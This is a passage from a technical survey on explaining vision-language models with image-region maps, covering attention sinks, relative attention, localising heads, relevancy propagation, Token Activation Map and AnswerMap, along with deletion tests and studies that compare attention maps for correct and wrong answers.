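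LLaVA-1.5-7B, a VLM from 2023 that several of the studies below use, has 32 layers with 32 attention heads each, which gives 1,024 attention maps for every word. Earlier words also influence the next one, as they did in captioners. In Qwen's answer, "noodles" comes straight after "stir-fried vegetables", which may have helped the model predict it.

### Raw attention and its sinks

When an attention head processes text token $i$, it gives a weight $\alpha_{ij}$ to every token $j$ up to that point, text and image alike. The weights sum to one, and the head's output is

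$$o_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij} v_j$$

where $v_j$ is the vector that the head reads from token $j$. The simplest region map takes the weights on the image tokens and lays them over the picture.

Such maps often highlight patches that have nothing to do with the word. Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *See What You Are Told*, noticed that these patches stay in the same places whatever the word is. In one photograph, LLaVA-1.5 gives high weights to the same irrelevant patches for "knife" and "cup". The researchers call the tokens for these patches visual attention sinks, after the known tendency of language models to put a lot of weight on tokens with little meaning, such as full stops and the marker that starts the text.

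A sink has extremely large values in a few fixed entries of its vector, and the same entries are large in the start marker. In LLaVA-1.5-7B they are numbers 1415 and 2533. For a token with vector $x$ of length $D$, Kang and colleagues compute

$$\phi(x) = \max_{d \,\in\, \text{sink entries}} \frac{|x_d|}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{D}\sum_{k} x_k^2}}$$

and call the token a sink if $\phi$ is at least 20. With 4,096 entries, this means that a single entry accounts for at least a tenth of the vector's squared length.

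A sink adds little to the head's output despite its high weight, because its $v_j$ is short. Suppose a sink has a weight of 0.30 and a $v_j$ of length 0.1, and a patch of the racket has a weight of 0.05 and a $v_j$ of length 2. The sink adds a vector of length 0.03 to the output and the patch adds one of length 0.10, although the attention map makes the sink look six times as important. Kang and colleagues measured these contributions and found that sinks add much less than other image tokens. When they stopped the text from attending to the sinks, LLaVA's performance barely changed, whereas blocking the same number of random image tokens lowered it considerably.

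However, the weight that sinks absorb does seem to matter. Kang and colleagues moved 60% of the weight on sinks, including those in the text, to the other image tokens. When they did this only in heads that already attended mostly to non-sink parts of the image, LLaVA-1.5-7B's reported accuracy rose from 62.0% to 63.5% on the GQA benchmark and from 78.5% to 78.6% on VQAv2. Doing it in every head left the model unable to produce usable answers, and it scored zero on all three benchmarks they tried. This is probably because a head with nothing to add has to put its weight where it has little effect. It's therefore reasonable to remove sinks from a map, but not to conclude that the model could work without them.

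### Relative attention

Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues (2025), in *MLLMs Know Where to Look*, deal with irrelevant patches without having to identify them. They run the model twice on the same image $x$, once with the question $q$ and once with the generic request $q'$, "Write a general description of the image." They then divide one attention map by the other, patch by patch:

$$A_{\text{rel}}(x, q) = \frac{A(x, q)}{A(x, q')}$$

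Each $A$ is the attention from the position where the answer starts, averaged over the heads of a layer. In LLaVA-1.5, each image token represents one patch. Some other VLMs first combine the patches into fewer tokens. For these models, Zhang and colleagues also multiply by the attention from each token to the patches.

If a sink gets a weight of 0.20 both times, its relative attention is 1. If a street sign gets 0.03 under a question about the sign and 0.01 under the generic request, its relative attention is 3. The division also removes any fixed centre bias.

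But relative attention can exaggerate regions that the model hardly attended to. A patch of sky with a weight of 0.0004 for the question and 0.0001 for a general description scores 4, more than the sign. Relative attention can also understate the main subject of a photograph, which may score close to 1 even when the question is about it, because a general description needs it as well. It therefore works best for small things that a description would skip.

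Zhang and colleagues wanted to locate small details in images. They used TextVQA, a benchmark of questions about writing in photographs, and compared the relative attention inside the box around the correct text with the average for all boxes of the same size. The ratio was above 1 in most layers of four VLMs, and it was about as high for questions the models answered incorrectly as for those they answered correctly. A ratio above 1 does not by itself show that a model found the correct text, because a model that attended to any writing in the photograph would also score above 1. Comparing attention to the correct text with attention to other text in the same photograph would test this.

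Zhang and colleagues also tested the maps in a practical way. They cropped the image around the area that a map marked, enlarged the crop, and gave it to the model along with the original. These are the accuracies they report on TextVQA:

| How the crop was chosen | LLaVA-1.5 (%) | InstructBLIP (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No crop | 47.80 | 33.48 |
| CLIP, an image-text matching model | 48.55 | 39.61 |
| YOLO, an object detector | 48.84 | 36.49 |
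| SAM, a segmentation model | 49.42 | 39.23 |
| Gradient at the pixels | 51.67 | 42.23 |
| Relative attention | 55.17 | 45.44 |
| Attention multiplied by its gradient | 56.06 | 45.71 |

The crops from outside tools are a useful control because enlarging part of a picture can help even if the part is poorly chosen. For InstructBLIP, which takes images of only 224 × 224 pixels, CLIP's crops produce about half the gain that relative attention does. For LLaVA-1.5 they produce only a tenth of it, so the model's own attention clearly adds something there.

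Cropping images around the human-drawn boxes raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy from about 47% to about 64%, averaged over all sizes of text. Crops based on relative attention produced less than half of that gain. This doesn't quite fit the claim that these models "consistently know where to look", although some of the shortfall could come from the step that turns a map into a box.

The map covers only the start of the answer, which is enough for a short answer like "Main Street" but shows little about which region the model relied on for the fifth dish in a sentence about five. Zhang and colleagues also found that their crops helped least with counting and relations between objects, because a single crop can show only one region.

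### A few localising heads

In *Your Large Vision-Language Model Only Needs A Few Attention Heads*, Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025) looked for individual heads whose attention reliably falls on the object a phrase describes, instead of averaging over heads. They gave each model 1,000 images from RefCOCO, a dataset of photographs with phrases such as "third from right", and recorded the attention from the last text token to the image.

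A localising head has to meet two criteria. Its total weight on the image, averaged over the examples, must exceed a threshold, which is 0.24 for LLaVA-1.5-7B. Most heads fail this. Its weight must also be concentrated in one place. To measure this, Kang and colleagues mark every cell whose weight is above the map's mean and group neighbouring marked cells into clusters $C_1, \dots, C_N$. They then compute the spatial entropy

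$$H = -\sum_{n=1}^{N} P(C_n) \log P(C_n), \qquad P(C_n) = \frac{|C_n|}{\sum_m |C_m|}$$

Twenty marked cells in one cluster have an entropy of $H = 0$, two clusters of ten have 0.69, and twenty isolated cells have 3.0. For each image, Kang and colleagues list the ten heads with the lowest entropy, then keep the three heads that appear most often across these lists.

Neither criterion checks whether the cluster is on the right object. A head that put all of its image weight on one sink would get a perfect entropy of zero. The heads therefore need to be compared with human-drawn outlines, and this comparison supports the method. In every model tested, heads that appeared on the lists more often also overlapped more with the correct object, with a rank correlation above 0.7. Choosing the best-looking heads separately for each image works much less well than using fixed heads. With LLaVA-1.5-13B,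 it found the right box for 67.4% of RefCOCO phrases, compared with 87.2% for three fixed heads.

To locate an object, Kang and colleagues smooth the three maps, add them up, apply a threshold and draw a box around what remains. A box counts as correct if its overlap with the human-drawn box is at least half of the two boxes' combined area. With LLaVA-1.5-7B they report 86.5% on RefCOCO, close to the 87.0% of Shikra-7B, a VLM fine-tuned to output boxes. The best earlier method without such training scored 65.0%. On the related task of outlining the object, LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 74.2 with three heads, compared with 70.3 with one and 65.4 with five.

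This localisation is far better than that of the attention-free models of 2016, although the task is different and perhaps easier, since the phrase describes the object directly. Kang and colleagues call the heads an innate property of VLMs, but their evidence doesn't establish this. They don't compare models trained with and without phrases paired with boxes, which a VLM's training data may include.

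The maps show where the described object is, which isn't necessarily what an answer depends on, but they can help explain mistakes. When LLaVA-1.5-13B failed to find the third banana from the right, one localising head had attended to both the third and the fourth, which suggests that the model had found the bananas but miscounted them.

### Relevance through the layers

All the maps so far show direct attention from one text token to the image, so they miss content that travels through other tokens. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, had already developed a way of following these indirect routes, before present-day VLMs existed. In each layer, they multiply every attention weight by the gradient of the chosen output $y$ with respect to that weight, drop the negative values and average over the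 $H$ heads:

$$\bar{A} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\left(\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^h} \odot A^h\right)^{+}$$

A table $R$ records how relevant each token is to every other. At the start, each token is relevant only to itself, so $R$ is the identity matrix. Each layer then updates it:

$$R \leftarrow R + \bar{A}R$$

Suppose the question is "What colour is the car?" In one layer, the token "colour" attends to a patch of the car with a gradient-weighted value of 0.5, so the car's relevance to "colour" is 0.5 after the first update. In the next layer, the position that predicts the answer attends to "colour" with a value of 0.4 and doesn't attend to the car. The second update adds 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 to the car's relevance to the answer. A raw attention map for the answer would give the car a value of zero.

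The gradients also reduce the effect of sinks. The gradient with respect to an attention weight depends on the vector $v_j$ that the head reads from the token, so if that vector is nearly zero, the gradient is too. A sink with a weight of 0.30 can then add almost nothing to the map.

Chefer and colleagues designed the method to explain a single output from much shallower networks, and added rules for networks that process image and text in separate streams. In a VLM with dozens of layers, small errors from each layer accumulate. Shen applied the method to Qwen2.5-VL-32B and averaged the maps of all the words in each answer. The averaged maps had a rank correlation of −0.153 with the human sharpening maps of Das and colleagues, worse than a random map. Using only the last 12 layers raised the correlation to 0.171.

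#### GLIMPSE

GLIMPSE is Shen's version of the method for whole responses. It gives more weight to heads whose attention falls where the gradient is positive, and it multiplies each layer's contribution by a layer weight $\alpha_\ell$. If $E_\ell$ is the combined attention of layer $\ell$, rescaled so that each row sums to one, the update is

$$R \leftarrow R + (I + \alpha_\ell E_\ell)R = 2R + \alpha_\ell E_\ell R$$

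The doubling affects every entry of the table equally, so only the last term changes the pattern.

The weight of layer $\ell$ combines the size of its gradients with a fixed preference for later layers, proportional to $e^{0.2\ell}$. In a 64-layer network, this preference alone would put about 98% of the weight on the last 20 layers, although large gradients in an early layer can partly offset it. Without the preference, the correlation with human maps falls from 0.250 to −0.167. Using only the last 20 layers gives 0.237, so the early layers add little.

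After computing a map $R_t$ for each word $t$ of the response, GLIMPSE combines them:

$$R_{\text{response}} = \sum_t \beta_t R_t, \qquad \beta_t = \frac{p_t\,a_t}{\sum_k p_k\,a_k}$$

Here $p_t$ is the probability the model assigned to the word, and $a_t$ is the average relevance of the question's tokens to it. Words with high probability and high relevance to the question count most, whereas in a whole-caption Grad-CAM map they count least.

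GLIMPSE's weighting is useful for seeing where a mostly correct answer came from, but less suitable for finding mistakes. For example, Qwen gave "noodles" a low probability, so the word has little influence on the combined map. The mistake is visible only in the word's own map, which highlights a region with nothing like noodles in it.

Shen reports a rank correlation with human maps of 0.250 for GLIMPSE and 0.015 for raw attention. GLIMPSE also did best of the automatic methods on deletion and insertion tests. However, Shen selected the settings that gave the best results. If Shen used the comparison with human maps to choose them, GLIMPSE may favour layers whose maps happen to look human, and its correlation is weaker evidence about the model than it would be with settings fixed in advance.

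### Token Activation Map

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Token Activation Map to Visually Explain Multimodal LLMs*, use neither attention nor gradients. Their method, TAM, returns to the idea of class activation mapping. A VLM's final layer has a weight vector $w_t$ for every word $t$ in its vocabulary, and it normally multiplies these vectors by the features at the latest text position to choose the next word. Li and colleagues multiply them by the final features of the image tokens, $F^v$, instead:

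$$A_t = [F^v w_t]_+$$

where $[\cdot]_+$ sets negative values to zero. This gives one number for each image token, and the number is high where the token's features match the word.

These raw maps resemble one another too much. In a picture of a table setting, the map for "fork" also highlights the plate, which the model has just mentioned. Li and colleagues treat this overlap as interference from earlier words and subtract it. They estimate the interference as an average of the maps of all the earlier words $k$, including those in the question, weighted by how strongly each word's features match the current word:

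$$E_t = \frac{\sum_k r_k A_k}{\sum_k r_k}, \qquad r_k = [f_k \cdot w_t]_+$$

Here $f_k$ is the final feature vector at word $k$, and earlier copies of the same word get $r_k = 0$. The finished map is

$$\text{TAM}_t = \big[\,\mathcal{D}(A_t - s E_t)\,\big]_+, \qquad s = \frac{A_t \cdot E_t}{E_t \cdot E_t}$$

The factor $s$ is the least-squares value, which makes the difference between the two maps as small as possible. $\mathcal{D}$ is a noise filter.

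Take the caption "A plate and a fork", with made-up values for three parts of the picture. Suppose that only "plate" and "and" match "fork" at all, with $r$ values of 3 and 1:

| | Plate | Fork | Tablecloth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw map for "plate" | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Raw map for "and" | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Interference $E$ | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Raw map for "fork" | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Difference, with $s = 1$ | −1 | 3 | 0 |
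| After setting negatives to zero | 0 | 3 | 0 |

The interference on the plate, for example, is (3 × 8 + 1 × 0)/4 = 6. The factor $s$ is (5 × 6 + 5 × 2 + 1 × 1)/(6² + 2² + 1²) = 41/41 = 1. The raw map for "fork" doesn't separate the fork from the plate, but the finished map does.

The noise filter sorts the nine values in each 3 × 3 block of cells and takes a weighted average, giving the most weight to those in the middle of the order. If the weights sum to one, a block with one 9 and eight zeros gives about 0.5, compared with 1 for a plain average and 0 for a median filter.

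#### What the subtraction can remove

Subtraction works well when two words refer to different things, but it can fail when they refer to the same thing. In "The animal is a dog", the raw maps for "animal" and "dog" would probably both highlight the dog. If "animal" dominates the interference and the two maps are proportional, subtraction leaves the map for "dog" blank.

Questions about attributes could cause a worse error. Suppose a photograph shows a red car and a red hydrant, and the question asks what colour the car is. The raw map for "red" has a value of 5 on each object. If all the interference comes from "car" in the question, with a value of 5 on the car and 0 on the hydrant, then $s = 1$ and the finished map highlights only the hydrant. Li and colleagues show some colour maps that look sensible, but they give no scores for attributes.

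A more basic limitation is that in most VLMs, the raw map for a word such as "red" can't change with the question. The image comes before the question and each token can attend only to earlier ones, so the image tokens' features can't depend on the question. The map in the additive model of Zhou and colleagues can't change with the question either, but it does break down the word's score. The raw map in a VLM doesn't, because the final features of the image tokens aren't used to choose the word. TAM shows where the image tokens contain something that matches the word, but not whether the model used it.

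#### How Li and colleagues score it

The main test uses captions that VLMs wrote for 5,000 COCO photographs. For words that name objects, the score is the overlap between the highlighted area and the human-drawn outline. For function words such as "and" or "the", Li and colleagues assume that the map should be blank, and the score is the share of the map that stays below a threshold. They combine the two scores $a$ and $b$ as $2ab/(a+b)$, which is low if either one is low. These are their figures for Qwen2-VL-2B, in percentages:

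| Map | Object words | Function words | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 8.20 | 92.87 | 15.07 |
| Raw map | 21.23 | 51.93 | 30.14 |
| With subtraction only | 22.41 | 69.03 | 33.84 |
| With noise filter only | 24.82 | 43.34 | 31.57 |
| TAM | 27.37 | 68.44 | 39.10 |

TAM also had the best combined score on two other datasets, and across seven VLMs it improved on the raw map by 5.45 to 11.01 points on COCO. But the subtraction alone raises the score for object words by only 1.18 points, and most of its benefit comes from function words such as "and". Blank maps for these words look tidier, but whether they are better depends on what the maps are for. Shen keeps the maps for function words, arguing that these words can be decisive for what a VLM writes next. If Shen is right, some of the signal TAM removes is genuine.

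Li and colleagues say that their scores measure plausibility, meaning agreement with what people expect, and not faithfulness. They argue that deletion tests can't work for VLMs because removing part of an image changes the text the model writes. Researchers can avoid this problem by keeping the original words fixed and recording how their probabilities change, as Ramanishka and colleagues did with captions.

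### What each method requires

| Method | What it needs | Computation | Question that the map answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | Attention weights | One forward pass | Where did this token's attention go? |
| Relative attention | Attention weights | Two forward passes | Where did the question draw more attention than a general request? |
| Localising heads | Attention weights, and about 1,000 image-phrase pairs to choose the heads once | One forward pass | Where is the thing that this phrase describes? |
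| Relevancy propagation | Attention weights and gradients in every layer | One forward and one backward pass per word explained | Which patches raised this word's score through attention, directly or indirectly? |
| GLIMPSE | The same | One forward pass, and one backward pass for every token of the response | Which patches did so for the response as a whole? |
| TAM | Final features and output weights | One forward pass | Which image tokens match this word, beyond what matches earlier words? |

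Relative attention adds a modest amount of computing time. Zhang and colleagues measured 1.16 extra seconds per question for LLaVA-1.5 on a graphics processor, compared with 0.17 seconds for each token of the answer, and the extra time doesn't grow with the length of the answer. GLIMPSE takes longer for longer answers because it runs one backward pass per token, so a 60-token answer takes 60 backward passes through a model with 32 billion parameters. Shen calls it lightweight, which is fair compared with methods that rerun the model on hundreds of masked images.

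Attention weights can also be hard to get, because the fast routines that most VLMs now use never store them. Li and colleagues had to rewrite part of the model to include attention maps in their comparison. TAM avoids this problem. All six methods need access to the model's internals, though, so none works on a commercial VLM that returns only text. Researchers still need occlusion for those models.

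## Do these maps show what the answer depended on?

Most region maps for VLMs start from attention weights. Researchers disagreed about what such weights explain long before present-day VLMs existed. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace found that very different attention weights could lead a text model to the same prediction, and concluded that attention doesn't faithfully explain predictions. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied the same year with *Attention is not not Explanation*. According to Liu, Li and colleagues in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (2022), the reply disputes the experiments and argues that attention can be faithful in some cases.

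Both sides can be right, because the effect of an attention weight depends on the vector it multiplies. Suppose a layer reads the vector $v_1$ from one patch and $v_2$ from another. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, its output is $0.9v_1 + 0.1v_2$, and swapping the weights gives $0.1v_1 + 0.9v_2$. If the two vectors are the same, the outputs are too, so the map highlights the other patch but the answer doesn't change. If one represents a red car and the other a blue hydrant, the swap could easily change the answer. So the question has to be settled by experiment for each kind of model.

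### Does the highlighted region support the answer?

Attention weights are never negative, so an attention map can't distinguish evidence for an answer from evidence against it. A model that answers "red" about the fire hydrant might attend strongly to the yellow cap, although the cap makes "red" less likely. Liu, Li and colleagues test for this by finding the region $R$ with the largest weight, ignoring the sign, and removing it. If $p^a$ is the probability of the model's original answer, the change is

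$$\Delta C = p^a(I) - p^a(I \setminus R)$$

If the map gives $R$ a positive weight but $\Delta C$ is negative, the answer became more likely without a region that the map marked as supporting it. Liu, Li and colleagues call this a faithfulness violation. A negative weight with a positive $\Delta C$ is also a violation.

They applied the test to text classifiers and to four VQA models, two of them transformers and two with simpler attention. They removed regions in three different ways and averaged the results. These are the violation rates on the VQA 2.0 benchmark for attention weights alone and in combination with their gradients:

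| Map | Violations (%) |
|---|---|
| Attention | 40 |
| Attention × sign of the gradient | 27 |
| Attention × size of the gradient | 25 |
| Attention × gradient | 6 |

The two middle rows show two separate reasons why gradients help. Multiplying by the gradient's sign leaves the largest weight on the same region, so the fall from 40% to 27% comes entirely from marking some of those regions as evidence against the answer. Multiplying by the gradient's size keeps every weight positive, so the fall from 40% to 25% comes entirely from picking different regions. Liu, Li and colleagues emphasise the sign, but picking a better region helps about as much.

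The 6% violation rate is probably a little too low. Attention times gradient estimates how far the answer's score would fall if the attention weight were zero, and setting the weight to zero is one of the three ways they remove a region. The test therefore partly compares the map with the quantity it approximates. The low rate also may not carry over to VLMs with dozens of layers, because adding layers to the text classifiers increased the violations of almost every method.

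The 40% failure rate could occur even if the region with the most attention never worked against the answer, because the test counts any rise in the answer's probability as a failure, however small. Removing an irrelevant region might raise the probability slightly about as often as it lowers it, so a map that always picked irrelevant regions would fail roughly half the time. The top region could therefore be irrelevant for 80% of the questions and helpful for the rest. Raw attention looks bad whether its top regions are irrelevant or harmful, but these are different faults.

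Tests that remove many regions at once can miss both faults. In two of the VQA models, raw attention did about as well as attention times gradient on some of these tests, despite violation rates of about 40%.

### Asking about one strip at a time

*AnswerMap*, from September 2026, doesn't use attention at all. It cuts the image into $K$ horizontal strips and $K$ vertical ones, shows the VLM each strip alone, and asks whether the thing in the query is there. The model doesn't have to write anything, because the method takes the scores $z$ of "yes" and "no" as the first word of the answer and converts them into a probability:

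$$p = \frac{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}}{e^{z_{\text{yes}}} + e^{z_{\text{no}}}}, \qquad M_{ij} = p^{\text{row}}_i\, p^{\text{col}}_j$$

The value of a cell is the probability for its row times the probability for its column. Take a 2 × 2 grid in which the rows get 0.9 and 0.1 and the columns get 0.2 and 0.8:

| | Left column (0.2) | Right column (0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Top row (0.9) | 0.18 | 0.72 |
| Bottom row (0.1) | 0.02 | 0.08 |

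The map puts the object at the top right, although the model never received that cell on its own. An 8 × 8 map takes 16 runs of the model, whereas occlusion on the same grid takes 65. The method also works on closed models that return the probabilities of their output words, and the paper shows examples from one, GPT-6-sol.

Each strip tests whether part of the image is enough to produce the answer. In a photograph of two tennis players, any strip that contains a racket should get a "yes", so the map shows both rackets, where ordinary occlusion might show neither. But if one racket is at the top left of a two-by-two grid and the other at the bottom right, every row and column contains a racket. If each strip gets a "yes" with probability 0.9, all four cells get 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, including the two empty ones. *AnswerMap* acknowledges this limitation.

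Wide strips give a coarse map, but very thin ones cut objects into unrecognisable slices. In one comparison, maps with 40 rows and 40 columns agreed much less with where the model pointed than maps with six of each did. Multiplying a 3 × 3 map by a 5 × 5 map gave better agreement than a single 8 × 8 map, though both took 16 runs.

A more basic concern is that the map comes from the model's answers to 16 other questions. If a VLM guesses the colour of a sofa from the wording of the question, it can still recognise the sofa in a strip of the image. The map would then mark the sofa correctly, although the original answer didn't depend on it. So locating an object accurately isn't enough to show that the map reflects what the answer depended on.

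### Removing the marked region

The researchers who designed AnswerMap checked it with a deletion test, so they were testing their own method. They took questions that Qwen3-VL-4B had answered correctly, turned the eight highest cells of each 8 × 8 map grey, and asked again. This hides an eighth of the image. The table shows how often the answer changed on TextVQA and on GQA, which asks about objects and their relations:

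| How the region was chosen | TextVQA (%) | GQA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AnswerMap | 53.4 | 22.4 |
| Occlusion | 48.8 | 18.2 |
| Relevancy propagation | 36.8 | 17.1 |
| Token Activation Map | 33.2 | 8.8 |
| Attention, best layer | 18.8 | 3.0 |
| Attention, multiplied through the layers | 9.5 | 3.4 |
| Random | 8.2 | 4.5 |

AnswerMap's lead over occlusion is small. On TextVQA, it was 4.6 points for this model but only 0.8, 0.8 and 0.4 points for three others. With 400 questions, the standard error of a share near 50% is about 2.5 points, so the results don't establish that AnswerMap's maps are more faithful than occlusion maps. AnswerMap does get about the same result with a quarter of the runs.

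Attention does much worse. On GQA, removing the regions with the most attention changed fewer answers than removing random ones. Attention sinks would explain this. The researchers chose the best layer by how well its attention located described objects in a separate dataset. They didn't include maps designed to avoid sinks, such as relative attention or maps from a few localising heads. The result is strong evidence against using a whole layer's attention as a map, but it provides little evidence about those methods.

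Even with AnswerMap, more than three quarters of the correct GQA answers stayed correct. The map may not have covered the evidence, but the model might also have guessed the answer from the words or used similar evidence elsewhere in the image. *AnswerMap* reports that Song, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that visual attention is more faithful for some inputs than for others, and that often no single attended region is necessary. We would expect this when evidence is duplicated, as with the two rackets.

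Attention can sometimes show what an answer depends on. *Decompose, Look, and Reason* (2026) trained a VLM with a component that grounds its reasoning in the image, then ran a deletion test by masking the regions that component attended to most. Accuracy on V\* Bench, which asks about small details in large photographs, fell from 83.8% to 36.5%. Masking the same number of random regions lowered it only to 77.7%. The component's training may have made its attention more faithful than usual. The questions probably helped too, because a small detail seldom has a duplicate elsewhere in the photograph.

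### Attention behind right and wrong answers

Other studies compare the attention maps for right and wrong answers. This does not test faithfulness, because a faithful map of a wrong answer should show whatever caused the error. But many people use attention maps to decide whether to trust an answer, so it matters whether attention is related to correctness.

Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models*, tested whether a VLM is more likely to be right when its attention is sharply focused. They averaged the attention from the answer to the image over all heads, then measured its focus by entropy, which is low when a few patches have most of the weight, and by the number of separate clusters beyond the first. Over 3,090 questions, the correlation with correctness was −0.012 for entropy and 0.001 for clusters, and neither differed reliably from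 zero. Mann, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks*, give the same figures for the same questions, so their paper isn't independent confirmation.

Neither measure depends on where the evidence is, so a map focused on a sink scores as well as one focused on the right patch. More clusters aren't always worse, since comparing how full two cups are requires two. About two thirds of the 3,090 questions were about counting or spatial relations, and most of the rest were about whether an object was present. Focus could help with one kind of question and hurt with another, leaving the pooled correlation near zero.

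Attention did contain some information about whether an answer was correct. A classifier trained on attention from all 32 layers separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.725, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A classifier that used the model's internal features from a single layer reached 0.956. So a person looking at one heatmap probably can't tell whether to trust the answer.

Mann and colleagues also masked the 30% of patches with the most attention, which lowered accuracy by 8.2 points for LLaVA-1.5 and 11.3 for PaliGemma. They conclude that attention is "causally necessary". But hiding almost a third of an image would lower accuracy somewhat wherever the mask was placed, and random masks lowered it by 6.1 points in *Decompose, Look, and Reason*. The experiment also removes patches rather than attention, so at most it shows that the model needed the content of those patches.

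The second study, *Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), does use the location of the evidence. It measured each layer's attention to the part of the image that people had marked as relevant to the question. Deep layers attended to that part much more than to the rest of the image, even when the answer was wrong. Zhang and colleagues' relative attention had shown a similar pattern on questions about text. In one example from *Seeing but Not Believing*, the model attends to the right place but wrongly connects "logitech" with "nano receiver", perhaps because the two often appear together in its training text.

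The researchers describe such models as perceiving the evidence but failing to use it, which attention alone doesn't show. A model that attended to a sign but misread the letters would have the same attention map as one that read them correctly and ignored them. *SPD-Faith Bench* (2026) gives examples in which attention falls on the right region but the text describes the wrong attribute, and others in which attention misses the region.

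The third study seems to contradict the second. In *Large Vision–Language Models Get Lost in Attention*, Xi, Tian and colleagues (2026) examined 100 right and 100 wrong answers to POPE, a benchmark that asks whether a named object is in the picture. They found that the object was involved in 13.1% of interactions when the answer was right and 4.2% when it was wrong. They conclude that VLMs often misdirect their attention.

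These percentages don't measure attention from the answer to the image. Xi and colleagues drew a link between two image patches whenever one attended to the other with a weight of at least 0.1, then counted the share of links with at least one end on the object. This share depends on the object's size. If an object covers a fraction $f$ of the patches and the links fall at random, the expected share is

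$$1 - (1-f)^2$$

which is 13.1% for an object that covers 6.8% of the image and 4.2% for one that covers 2.1%. Small objects are harder to recognise, so the wrong answers may simply have involved smaller objects. POPE also asks about absent objects, which have no patches. If those questions were in the sample, each would have added a zero to its group's average. Comparing right and wrong answers about objects of the same size would show whether attention makes any difference.

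### How far the measures explain the conflict

| Study | What it measures | Right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Mann and colleagues | How focused the answer's attention is, wherever it falls | No clear difference |
| Liu, Chen and colleagues | How much attention falls on the marked evidence, layer by layer | High for both in deep layers |
| Xi and colleagues | Share of strong links between patches that involve the object | 13.1% and 4.2% |

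All three results could hold for the same model. Suppose a photograph has a small dog in the corner, and a VLM says there is no dog. In the deep layers, the answer may attend to the dog more than to an average patch. Sinks elsewhere may take most of the weight, so the map as a whole is focused on the wrong places. Because the dog covers few patches, few links between patches involve it.

The choice of heads also matters. *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision* (2026) shows examples in which the 20 heads most responsible for finding a described object keep the attention on it. Without those heads, the attention moves away and the model draws its box in the wrong place. But choosing heads doesn't make Mann and colleagues' measures of focus good predictors of correctness. Even with only the heads that contributed most directly to the answer, attention features explained at most 8% of the variation in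 correctness.

Xi and colleagues give the clearest reason to distrust averages over all heads. They replaced the attention scores in selected heads and layers with random noise, and accuracy barely changed. On VMCBench, a collection of visual questions, LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy even rose from 48.7% to 50.7% when they replaced scores in layers 18 to 23. The gain may be partly because they picked the layers and heads by trying several settings on the same benchmark. Still, if noise does no harm, the learned weights in those heads can't have had much effect on which image regions the model used. Averaging them into a region map adds patterns that hardly affect the answers.

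Some heads and layers are essential, however, and a map needs to be based on those. The same replacement in layers 2 to 13 reduced LLaVA's accuracy to 30.5%. In another VLM, LLaVA-OneVision-7B, replacing the scores in every head of the last seven layers reduced accuracy to 30.1%, compared with 67.8% when the researchers replaced only a middle group of heads.

The differences between the measures explain most of the apparent conflict, but not why a model gets an answer wrong while attending to the evidence. Removing the evidence from the image would help explain such an error. If the wrong answer changes, the model was probably using that part of the image and misreading it. If the answer stays the same, the attention may have had no effect. None of the three comparisons runs this test on individual wrong answers.

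*AnswerMap* reports a similar experiment on 223 cases in which Qwen3-VL-4B wrongly said that an object was in the picture. Removing the region that the map marked reversed 69.5% of those answers, compared with 11.2% for a random region. So most of these mistakes depended on something in the image, perhaps an object that looked like the one in the question. A map that highlights that region is faithful, even though the object in the question isn't there.

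### Evidence in the image tokens that doesn't reach the answer

Researchers can also look for the correct answer inside the image tokens. *Encoded but Unused* (Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues, 2026) does this for questions about an object's colour, material or shape. Like Token Activation Map, its method compares each image token's features with the words in the model's vocabulary. It does this in every layer and uses the words' ranks rather than their raw scores. For a yellow car, it calculates the share of competing colours that rank below "yellow" at the car's tokens. A small classifier then uses these shares from all layers to detect whether the tokens contain evidence for "yellow", and a second classifier checks for evidence of the car.

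The classifiers found evidence for both the object and the correct answer in 84.4% of LLaVA-1.6-7B's errors on photographs and 70.0% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's. Veikherman and colleagues conclude that most errors happen because the model fails to use information in its image tokens.

Classifiers like these make mistakes, so the researchers also calculated a lower bound. Let $\mu$ be the true share of errors in which the evidence was present, $n$ the share in which the classifiers found nothing, and $m$ the rate at which they find nothing when the evidence is truly missing. The errors with missing evidence contribute $(1-\mu)m$ to $n$, so

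$$n \ge (1-\mu)\,m \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \mu \ge 1 - \frac{n}{m}$$

Nobody can observe $m$ directly, so Veikherman and colleagues substitute the rate at which the classifiers find nothing after an edit that makes the object less visible, such as blurring it. They assume that this rate is no higher than $m$, because some evidence may survive the edit, and this assumption keeps the bound valid. For example, if the classifiers found nothing in 16% of errors before blurring and in 70% after, the evidence was present in at least 77% of errors. They report bounds of 77.5% for LLaVA and 61.0% for Qwen.

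These figures fit the finding that models can attend to the right place and still answer wrongly, but they don't show that this usually happened. The attribute classifier gets a human-drawn box around the object, whereas the VLM has to find the object itself. If the VLM attended to a red hydrant and called a yellow car red, the evidence for "yellow" would still be in the car's tokens, and the error would count as a failure to use it. The category therefore includes cases where the model attended to the wrong place as well as cases where it attended to the right place but failed to use the evidence there.

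Veikherman and colleagues then increased the attention to the object's region. This corrected errors twice as often when their classifiers had found the evidence as when they hadn't. In some of these errors, the model had evidently attended too little to the evidence.

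## Do current models look where people look, and does training them to do so help?

Most of the comparisons with human attention so far involve models built between 2015 and 2020. Those models differed in many ways, so it was hard to tell what made one model's attention more like a person's than another's. Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models*, trained four captioning models that differ in only two parts.

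### Four captioning models and the gaze of 49 people

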